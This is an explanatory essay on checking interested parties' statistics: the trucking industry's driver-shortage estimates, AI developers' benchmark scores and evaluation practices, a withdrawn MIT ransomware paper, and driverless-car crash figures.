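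A shortage could still persist if demand kept rising faster than new drivers could arrive, as Kenneth Arrow and William Capron argued in 1959 about engineers and scientists. Freight prices would then climb year after year, but they rise and fall in cycles. The largest cycle followed the pandemic, when the producer price index for long-distance truckload trucking rose from 145 in May 2020 to 232.5 two years later, then fell to 177.5 by August 2023. Employment at these carriers grew by 11.4 percent between July 2020 and August 2022. Drivers were probably scarce for part of that time, which is when the ATA published its record estimate, but the market responded within about two years.

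The committee concluded that claims of a long-term shortage are "spurious". This conclusion and the two papers by Burks and his coauthors are not three independent findings, because the committee's chapter takes its turnover chart, cost model and much of its argument from the 2023 paper. The committee did add its own wage and freight-price charts and interviews with drivers.

### Empty seats without a shortage

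If there is no long-term shortage, something else must explain carriers' complaints, and Burks's team and the committee both point to turnover. The share of jobs empty at any moment is the yearly turnover rate multiplied by the number of weeks it takes to fill a job, divided by 52. If filling a job takes three weeks, a large truckload carrier with 92.7 percent turnover will have about 5 percent of its jobs empty year-round, even if it can find a driver for every one.

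The table uses an assumed three weeks for each kind of carrier. Less-than-truckload carriers combine many small shipments and run between their own terminals. Private fleets belong to retailers and manufacturers that haul their own goods.

| Type of carrier | Average yearly turnover | Departures a week per 1,000 jobs | Empty seats per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truckload | 92.7% | 18 | 53 |
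| Small truckload | 77.6% | 15 | 45 |
| Private fleets | 15.0% | 3 | 9 |
| Less-than-truckload, long-distance drivers | 11.8% | 2 | 7 |

The manager of a large truckload carrier has to find 18 new drivers every week just to keep the same number, which must feel like a shortage. That feeling would also rise and fall with the economy. In early 2010, when other blue-collar jobs were scarce, turnover at large truckload carriers fell to 39 percent, which would leave about 2 percent of seats empty. By the spring of 2012, turnover had risen to 106 percent, which would leave 6 percent empty. Costello has said the shortage "absolutely did" go away during the Great Recession.

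Turnover alone doesn't reproduce the ATA's estimates. Burks's team puts long-distance truckload drivers, broadly defined, at about a fifth of the country's roughly 2 million heavy-truck drivers, or 400,000. If each vacancy took three weeks to fill, turnover would leave about 21,000 of their seats empty. Each vacancy would have to last more than 11 weeks for that number to reach the ATA's 81,000. The ATA isn't counting empty seats, so the two numbers needn't agree, but turnover explains why carriers believe in a shortage better than it explains the size of the estimate.

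Carriers could cut turnover, but doing so costs money. In the cost model of Burks's team, a carrier chooses how hard to work each truck and how much to pay per load. Drivers quit when they get too little work to earn a living or so much that they rarely get home. The carrier can reduce quitting by raising pay or by running its trucks less efficiently so that drivers get home, or it can accept the quitting and train replacements. The cheapest mix always includes some quitting:

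Quit rate = truck cost ÷ [drivers per truck × training cost × (2 × drivers' sensitivity × training cost − 1)]

Here, sensitivity means how readily drivers quit when their workload isn't what they want. When training is cheap, each quit costs the carrier less, so the quit rate that is best for the carrier goes up. Expensive trucks also raise that rate, because the carrier has to keep them moving.

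In 1997 J.B. Hunt, a large carrier, tried the alternative of high pay and low turnover. It raised starting pay by 35 percent, closed its training school and hired only experienced drivers. Turnover and crashes both fell by about half. In 2002 the company cut starting pay back to near its old level, which Burks's team takes as a sign that the approach was not cheaper. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Hunt was also moving from long-distance truckload work into hauling containers to and from railways. By hiring only experienced drivers, it may also have left the training, and some of the turnover, to its competitors. But the case does suggest that people will stay in the job if it pays enough.

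### The association's replies

The ATA has never claimed that every kind of trucking is short of drivers. When Burks and Monaco's article came out, Costello replied that they had trouble isolating long-distance truckload carriers, where he said the shortage lies. Burks's team agreed with him that the problem is concentrated there and that high turnover is not the same as a shortage.

Placing the shortage in the truckload segment makes the estimates harder to believe. If nearly all of the 81,000 missing drivers belonged in a segment that employs about 400,000, roughly one truckload job in six would have been unfilled. Costello told Transport Topics that sceptics should "go ask trucking companies" whether they can find enough drivers, but carriers with high turnover would complain whether or not there was a shortage.

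CCJ's *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage* reports a stronger reply from the ATA to the National Academies: carriers have enough applicants but not enough who meet the requirements, including age limits, drug and alcohol tests and a clean driving record. Some carriers report rejecting 90 percent of applicants. These rules do limit who can drive, and construction has no equivalent for most of them. OOIDA's executive vice president, Lewie Pugh, has also conceded that there may be "somewhat of an experienced driver shortage", which carries some weight because it goes against his association's position.

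But the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of how scarce qualified drivers are. If 50 qualified drivers each apply to one carrier and get the job, and 50 unqualified ones each apply to nine carriers and get no offers, the carriers reject 450 of 500 applications, or 90 percent, although half of the applicants are qualified. The ATA's figure also applies only to "some cases", so the average is presumably lower.

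The ATA also argued that the economists' definition of a shortage doesn't fit trucking. It described that definition as workers not existing "even when wages are raised". But Blank and Stigler define a shortage at the going wage, so one that higher pay would end still counts. The dispute is over whether such a shortage can last for decades. Strict entry rules explain a lasting shortage only if qualified people don't respond to higher pay.

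The ATA also objects that the economists ignored how long truckers spend away from home. That time away is a good reason to refuse the job at its current pay. It implies that trucking would have to pay well above construction to attract enough drivers, but trucking has mostly paid less.

Costello's remarks in 2022 came close to the economists' position. He said "supply and demand worked" to push up pay, and that rising pay had helped attract drivers, though not enough to make much difference. He also noted that many drivers were driving less because their pay had risen, which Burks and Monaco's study of entry and exit wouldn't pick up. If drivers cut their hours after a raise, a carrier needs more new drivers to move the same freight.

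### The critics' own numbers

OOIDA, whose members compete with other drivers for loads, gains when drivers are scarce. It also wants Congress to end the exemption that lets carriers avoid paying overtime, a change the ATA opposes. If the industry's problem is turnover, better pay is the natural remedy.

OOIDA's comparison of old forecasts with later estimates is still useful because it relies on the ATA's own published figures, which anyone can check. Other claims by the Foundation are weaker. It says the ATA has never shown its work, but this overlooks the detail in the 2005 study. It also argues that the ATA is "100% off" because no shortage exists, which assumes the conclusion.

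*ATA's driver shortage numbers fall short* (2023), in OOIDA's magazine Land Line, points out that states issue more than 400,000 new commercial licences a year. But bus drivers need these licences too, so this is not a count of new tractor-trailer drivers. The magazine also describes Burks and Monaco's article as a BLS report. Monaco worked at the BLS, but a senior official there said the article does not represent the agency's views.

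Burks and his coauthors have no obvious financial stake in the answer. Burks drove tractor-trailers from 1976 to 1988, before he became an economist. He and Monaco have some reputation invested in their position, like any researchers who have defended one for years.

### Research that did find excess demand

Independent studies of the shortage don't all agree. Richards and Rutledge, who wrote *COVID-19, Truck Rates and Trucking Shortages* (2023) with funding from the US Department of Agriculture, had no evident reason to favour trucking companies. They modelled a market in which drivers and carriers take time to find each other and then bargain over pay, so jobs can stay open even when wages are free to rise. They measured the shortage by comparing the rate at which jobs open with the rate at which they end.

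They found that the pandemic raised for-hire truckers' wages by about 38 percent, while the price of refrigerated haulage for food rose by nearly 50 percent. When the ratio of job openings to jobs lost rose 10 percent, truck rates rose roughly 4 percent and truck availability fell 8 percent. They concluded that the skills trucking needs don't match those of the workers it attracts, and suggested more public trucking schools if market incentives fail to draw in drivers.

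This is good evidence that a shortage of drivers contributed to the pandemic's transport problems. It is weaker evidence of a chronic shortage, since Burks's team also treats 2020 to 2022 as an exception, and economists would expect a working market to respond with something like the 38 percent pay rise. Richards and Rutledge agree that truckers respond to wages.

### The claim fades, and the market tightens

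By October 2025 the ATA had largely stopped talking about the number of missing drivers. Costello told its conference that the country had "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number", according to Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025). The association's president, Chris Spear, said, "We don’t lack people with CDLs", meaning commercial driver's licences. That year the shortage dropped off the American Transportation Research Institute's list of the industry's ten biggest worries for the first time in 21 years.

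The change partly follows the facts, because too many trucks had been competing for too little freight since 2022. It also suited the ATA's members at the time, because established carriers do better when some of the excess trucks leave. The Transportation Department had just moved to stop renewing the licences of about 200,000 non-citizen drivers, and the ATA told Overdrive that losing them wouldn't hurt.

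A year later drivers were scarce again. Costello told the 2026 conference that freight prices were recovering although there wasn't much more freight, with truckload volumes still about 8.6 percent below their 2022 peak. Lockridge's *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* (2026) reported that the recovery was "all supply driven", because rising costs and tougher enforcement had removed trucks and drivers. Carriers turned to higher pay, as the economists would predict. FleetOwner's *Driver pay is rising on fleet executives’ watch lists* (2026) quotes a J.B. Hunt executive saying in June that "we’re going to have to invest" in drivers' pay. By September two other fleets, Nussbaum and Roehl, had announced their second pay rise of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Nussbaum, Roehl Announce Second Driver Pay Increase This Year* (2026).

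These raises are a new test of whether higher pay attracts drivers. If drivers respond as Burks and Monaco found, more should enter the job within about a year, and freight prices should then level off. If truckers' pay pulls ahead of construction pay for several years and carriers still can't find enough drivers, the ATA's old position will look much stronger.

The early signs conflict. *ACT: For-hire trucking market remains tight as capacity expands* (Guthrie, 2026) reported in September that capacity was growing, but in October *Why Hiring Truck Drivers Is Getting Harder* (Lockridge, 2026) described a shrinking pool of drivers. The total number of drivers will be a poor guide for a while, because enforcement is removing some drivers while pay is attracting others. The number of people entering the job each month would be a better guide.

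### The shortage as a case for driverless trucks

A shortage makes driverless trucks easier to defend, because a truck that fills a vacant job doesn't displace a driver. In 2019 Costello thought driverless trucks were decades away from routine use. Land Line reported that in September 2023 the ATA cited the shortage to a House subcommittee as a reason to deploy them.

Companies that build driverless trucks make the same argument. Land Line's *‘Driver shortage’ myth can lead to big problems* (2025) quotes David Maday, the finance chief of the driverless truck company Aurora, telling an investor conference in March 2025 why the company had started with trucks and not taxis: "It’s a huge market, and there are driver shortages." Maday also said that a licensed truck driver costs three times as much as a gig driver, and he listed driver wages among the costs that Aurora could reduce. This second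 argument doesn't depend on a shortage, but if there is none, the savings come from wages that carriers would otherwise have paid to people willing to do the work.

Trucks that automate only part of the job could make turnover worse. Costello hoped in 2019 that driver-assistance technology would ease the shortage by making the work less stressful. But in the Burks team's model, when drivers mind the job less, carriers work them harder and pay them less, until they quit more often than before.

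The team also considered trucks that drive themselves on stretches of motorway while the driver sleeps. Their equations imply that if carriers needed 20 percent fewer drivers per truck, a carrier hauling the same freight would employ about 28 percent fewer drivers, because each truck would also carry more loads. Pay per load would rise by about 12 percent, but the quit rate would still go up by a quarter. If each vacancy took three weeks to fill, a large carrier that started with 92.7 percent turnover would have 6.7 percent of its seats empty, up from 5.3 percent. Its managers could then complain of a worse shortage while employing far fewer drivers. The model holds the amount of freight fixed, so if cheaper haulage brought in more loads, some of the lost jobs would return.

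## AI developers' own test scores

Few outsiders check AI developers' test scores, though anyone with access to a model can give it a test and count the right answers. That should make the scores easier to check than the trucking association's estimates of the driver shortage, but two honest testers can get very different scores from the same model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game test, rewards a model for finishing games in few moves compared with the number people needed, so a model can finish a game and still score poorly on it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

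### Choices that change a score

A developer can raise a score without saying anything false by choosing how to run the test and what to publish, for example by allowing several attempts at each task. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code. If a task counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, a model with a 70 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt will score 99.2 percent. So will a model that solves 99.2 percent of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. Someone who has to use the first answer needs to know the success rate on a single attempt, which could be anywhere between 70 and 99 percent.

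Developers also choose how much computing a model uses on a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. The maximum run cost ARC Prize $26,098 and the medium run $48,090, although more thinking usually costs more, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. Effort mattered much less in the harness adapted for OpenAI's models, where the model scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's 99.9 percent came from the high setting, while the maximum gave 98.6. Quoting the best of several settings is similar to quoting the best of ten runs, but milder, and here it added about a point.

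The software that asks the questions and marks the answers can greatly change a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA 65B has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A 2023 blog post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explained the gap. One program checked which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, while the other compared the probabilities of the full answers. The tools a model uses can affect its score less predictably. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, switching to Anthropic's Claude Code, a program that lets a model work through long tasks, raised one Claude model's accuracy and lowered another's.

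Scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of questions. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8 percent on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, for earlier versions of the test, ARC Prize reported top scores only on unpublished puzzles, to reduce the risk that models had already seen them or that developers had tuned their systems to them. The public games may just be easier, but a developer that quotes the public score still reports the higher number.

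Developers also choose which rivals to include in their charts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) called OpenAI's charts for its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "somewhat selected". Some included only OpenAI's models, and he thought the first chart made Anthropic's Fable 5.2 look expensive by showing it at its costliest setting.

A developer can also leave out a benchmark. EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) that OpenAI had reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. Readers can't tell why, but OpenAI may have been replacing the test, since Mowshowitz lists a second version, marked "internal", among the charts for the next release.

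### One model at 100 percent and 70.3 percent

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one. Both figures come from ARC Prize. Faisal (2026) gave the 100 percent figure in the opening lines of *ARC Prize 2026* and warned that it needed "a special test setup".

A reader who ignores the warning can rank the models wrongly. Mowshowitz's November post on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 gives the model 79 percent in the standard harness. That is 21 points below the 100 percent for OpenAI's model, but almost nine points above what OpenAI's model scored under the same conditions.

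That lead doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is the better player, because identical conditions can suit one model more than another. The official harness that OpenAI complained about in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so discarding it may hurt them more than a model that writes its plans in its visible notes. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. Also testing each model with its maker's settings would help settle the question.

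Mixing harnesses also exaggerates progress over time. The comparison that spread in September set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapted harness, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, from the standard one. The Next Web pointed out the mismatch after printing the comparison in its own launch coverage. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, about an eightfold increase rather than the thirteenfold increase the comparison implied. That is still a very large improvement.

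### What audits of published scores found

ARC-AGI-3 has unusually careful organisers. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how well people document scores in general. They gathered about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and matched up different names for the same model or test. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairings, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

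When only one party has reported a model's score on a benchmark, that party is usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for about 15 percent of pairings of a model with an agentic benchmark, which tests models on tasks that take many steps, and for under 1 percent of pairings with a safety benchmark. Agentic tests are the closest to doing a job, so developers' own figures matter most in debates about automation.

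In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported the same metric for the same model on the same benchmark. Their scores differed by more than 5 percent, the study's threshold, in 94 of those cases (51.9 percent). The study also gives a much lower figure of 7.2 percent, but that covers all of the roughly 900 pairings of model and benchmark with scores from more than one organisation, presumably including many where the organisations used metrics that can't be compared directly.

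The threshold doesn't account for chance. If a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on two runs of a 100-question test will differ by more than 5 points about 40 percent of the time. On a 1,000-question test, this will happen only about 1 percent of the time. The 51.9 percent therefore includes differences caused by chance as well as by testing conditions. It also counts disagreements in both directions, so it isn't evidence that developers inflate their scores.

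The findings on documentation are worse for developers. Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs at least the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and the maximum length of its answers. Reuel's team found at least one of the basic settings missing for 96.5 percent of results. In the 180 pairings of a model and a test where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, outsiders had filled in 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and developers 0.0 percent. The comparison is fair in that it covers the same models and tests, but it counts only what reached the database, so settings that a developer printed in a document the collection software missed would count as missing.

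*Evaluation Cards* takes much of its data from the database that *Every Eval Ever* describes, and the two teams share many members, so the studies aren't independent. Both teams also want people to adopt the reporting tools they have built, and a messy record makes those tools seem more necessary.

Batzner's team also reran some tests. They put three models through fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite from Stanford University, and compared the results with HELM's official records answer by answer. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores matched, which is roughly what random variation would produce. On a reasoning test, the official records held only empty answers from the model Pythia, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and slightly higher scores. On a third test, the two runs used different questions despite following the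 same procedure, because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. Three models are too few to estimate how often such problems happen. But neither HELM nor Batzner's team had an obvious reason to favour any of the models, so scores can evidently go wrong even when nobody has an interest in the result.

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 developers' technical reports drawn at random from 64 on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 8 of the 40 included any third-party evaluation. Developers had rerun the rival models they used for comparison under a single set-up in 8 reports, and had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere in 22. Copying is risky because marking software alone can change a score by 15 points, as it did for LLaMA.

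The sample covers most of the 64 reports, so the share of all 64 that include third-party evaluation is probably between 14 and 30 percent. The estimate doesn't cover the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody can download, or 80 open models whose documentation links to no paper. The developers of those 80 may well have disclosed less. The estimate also excludes tests that outsiders ran after release, which are easy to run on a model anyone can download.

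Türkoğlu used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to code the reports and one from xAI to settle disagreements. All three companies compete with developers whose reports their models judged, and no human has checked the coding. But a script checked every quotation against the original report. Türkoğlu also released the coding, so a sceptic could check all 40 reports by hand in a few days.

### The FrontierMath episode

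In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The problems were new, so a model couldn't have found the answers on the internet. That December OpenAI said its new model, o3, had scored over 25 percent, when no other available model had reached 2 percent.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing, for which it would see only the questions. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Epoch then disclosed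 the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying, although the contract would have let Epoch tell them.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept the agreement. The holdout set was meant to help with this, since a model that had memorised solutions should do worse on problems whose solutions its developer had never seen. But the holdout has only 50 problems, so it can reveal only a large difference. If a model's true score is 25 percent, chance alone can produce a gap of 13 points between the holdout and the other 250 problems.

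When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10 percent. TechCrunch reported at the time that Epoch suggested OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power, or a different selection of problems. Epoch thought OpenAI had used 180 problems from an early version, while Epoch had used 290 from a later one. If the later version kept the earlier problems, the selection can't account for the whole gap. A model that solved a quarter of the 180 problems, or 45, would still score about 16 percent on the 290, even if it solved none of the others.

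The released model was also different. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said the public version was smaller, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for cost and speed. OpenAI's December claim was accurate for a model and a computing budget that customers never got. The chart it published then also included a lower score close to Epoch's 10 percent, but most people remembered the 25 percent. The episode gives little support to the suspicion that OpenAI trained on the solutions, since a released model that had memorised them would probably have scored well above 10 percent.

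Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It now prints a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access beside the benchmark, with a link to a fuller statement. In June 2026 it also fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, because 42 percent had errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Earlier scores, including both of o3's, came from the faulty version. Models may have lost points for right answers, so those scores aren't directly comparable with new ones.

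The revised benchmark is already close to useless for telling the best models apart. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part, which now has 43 problems, two of them public. That score means the model missed about one problem. OpenAI commissioned part of the test and can see some of the problems. Even if that access gives it no advantage, its own report of a near-perfect score is weaker evidence than Epoch's results on the problems OpenAI can't see would be.

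### An outside tester that needs the developers

METR, a non-profit research group in California, is probably the best-known outside tester of AI models. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed people doing them or, where they had no timings, estimated how long people would take. They ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

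A model with a 27-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, which is not reliable enough for most jobs. If the odds of success double each time a task becomes half as long, the model would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person about seven hours and 94 percent of those that take a little under two. The test tasks also have clear instructions and answers that testers can check, unlike much of what people do at work. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do three days of an employee's job.

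The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for publicly available models on a new and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Individual estimates are imprecise. In August 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes, with an interval from about one hour to four and a half. At the current pace, the horizon would take about seven months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the growth from one hour to 27.

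METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and free computing. Donations fund it, many from people who worry about the dangers of powerful AI, and rapidly growing time horizons support that worry. METR therefore has an interest in reporting long time horizons, as do developers who want to impress customers. It has also published results that point the other way, notably a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, so it evidently doesn't publish only what helps its case.

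METR's dependence on developers for access is harder to deal with. To test a model before release, or to learn how a developer trained it, METR needs the developer's cooperation, which may come with conditions. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5, because OpenAI had shared confidential information. A tester in that position can still publish bad news, but readers can't see what the company might have asked it to remove. Developers can also favour friendly reviewers. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts got early access to the model and sceptics did not. Marcus is a long-standing sceptic, so he had a personal interest in the complaint.

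### Claims that a computer can check

A few claims can be checked so thoroughly that it hardly matters who makes them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude. Anthropic had a lot to gain, and the proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. But Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community, which doesn't work for Anthropic, certified the proof as correct the next day after several independent checks. Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that followed on November 25.

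Lean's checking program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. People still have to confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis and that the author hasn't added an extra assumption. Both checks are short, however long the proof is. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and its public library has contained a definition of the hypothesis since 2023, written by people with no stake in Anthropic's proof. A false proof would almost never pass these checks, so passing them is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, whether it comes from a company, a student or a rival.

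OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics manuscripts was more mixed. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, a kind of mistake that readers easily miss in a written proof but that Lean would reject. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians, about 45 percent of the papers came with code that a computer could check. For the others, readers have to trust the argument or work through it. The three withdrawals reflect only mistakes found within a day, so the true error rate may be higher than three in 722.

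Even a perfect proof checker can't verify everything a company says about a proof. Mowshowitz wrote in an October post on the manuscripts that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372, about 9 percent. Lean can confirm the solutions but not the number of problems attempted, which only OpenAI knows. Similarly, the Riemann proof is correct, but that doesn't show how much of it was Claude's work. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and readers have to rely on him and his employer for that account.

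## Safety and threat figures from companies and campaigners

Safety figures are harder to check than benchmark results, because anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark but nobody can rerun a car crash or a cyberattack. Serious harms are also rare, so a company may operate for years before its record is good evidence of safety. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier per mile than American drivers. Definitions also vary, and a "crash" can mean anything from a scraped bumper to a pile-up. The company that runs the system usually holds the logs, so outsiders often learn only what it chooses or has to report.

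### The 80 percent ransomware figure

Security vendors gain from alarming figures, because worried customers spend more on protection. In April 2025 two researchers at MIT's Sloan business school and two employees of Safe Security, which sells AI tools for measuring cyber risk, published a working paper on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that "80.83% of recorded ransomware events were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". The paper's summary made the stronger claim that AI "drives" 80 percent of attacks. The first claim is about the attackers rather than their methods, so it could count attacks made without AI by a gang that had once used a chatbot to polish an email.

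The stronger version of the claim spread. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said researchers had determined that AI powered 80 percent of attacks. MIT Sloan repeated the figure in a blog post originally headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence," according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September Dataconomy (2025) covered the claim, and a security bloggers' network syndicated a post about it by Rosenquist (2025). In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". He also attributed 189 attacks to a gang called ALPHV, apparently copying the figure from one of the paper's tables without checking it against the rest of the paper. The text and the other table give 155, because the first table swaps ALPHV's total with another gang's.

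The same tables show how the team arrived at 80.83 percent. They list ten "AI-associated" gangs that carried out 2,811 attacks in 2024, the same number the paper gives as its "total recorded ransomware events". Without two of those gangs, Play and Medusa, the total is 2,272, the number of attacks the team called AI-enabled. The team therefore counted every attack by eight gangs as AI-enabled and divided by the attacks of all ten, leaving out attacks by every other gang. If it had treated all ten as AI users, as the title of its table does, the result would have been 100 percent. The same calculation for 2023 gives 82.2 percent, so by this measure AI's share fell slightly during what the team called a surge.

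The evidence that the eight gangs used AI is also weak. For four of them, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reported in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of these advisories mentions AI. For Akira, which made 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which can't show that it used AI in 2024. Only one source has a title that describes a gang as already powered by AI. That gang, FunkSec, made 74 of the attacks, or 2.6 percent of the total.

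Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it described Emotet, a malware operation defunct for years, as AI-driven, and that no cited source supported its claim that the REvil gang used AI to set ransom demands. Critics also pointed to the authors' ties to Safe Security, which Techzine reported was funding the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board. The paper urged companies to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells. Gooding works for a security vendor too, but anyone can check her main point by searching the advisories for the word "AI".

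MIT took the paper down by 31 October 2025, the day after her article appeared. Michael Siegel, its lead author, promised a revised version and told reporters that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing and that "we should find a way to measure it", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). But the paper had given a figure to two decimal places, which implies that a way to measure it already existed. MIT Sloan rewrote its own article to remove references to the paper, according to the editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. In December 2026 the lists of new and recent publications in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *CAMS Research Framework* still didn't include a revised version.

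None of this shows how many attacks did involve AI. Gooding cites a 2025 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which found that criminals were using AI for phishing emails, voice cloning and sorting stolen data, but that malware that ran on AI had only been demonstrated in laboratories. Beaumont said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident. These accounts are good evidence that AI was not running whole attacks in 2025, but weaker evidence about smaller uses, because a phishing email that a chatbot wrote may look like any other. They also predate the far more capable models of 2026.

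### Driverless cars

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving but not their mileage, so outsiders often can't calculate a crash rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Tesla publishes comparisons for FSD (Supervised), a system that steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. The table shows the companies' figures alongside the main independent study of Waymo, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund.

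| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | IIHS study of Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human at the wheel | No | Yes | No |
| Miles | 271.3 million to June 2026 | 8.2 billion by early 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Roads in the comparison | City streets | All roads, including highways | City streets, no freeways |
| Crashes counted | Injuries; airbag deployments; serious injuries | Airbag deployments for Tesla, towed vehicles for the US average | Any crash that people would probably report to police |
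| Human baseline | Drivers in the same counties, weighted by where Waymo drives | All US vehicles | Drivers in the same areas and years |
| Headline result | 82% fewer injury crashes | "7x fewer major collisions" (November 2025) | 68% fewer crashes |

Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance, which implies about 1,024 for the humans and 183 for Waymo. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which works in its favour. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

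Waymo's most striking claim, 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 it would expect from human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent by chance alone. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time. But even if the true count were nine, the reduction would still be 84 percent.

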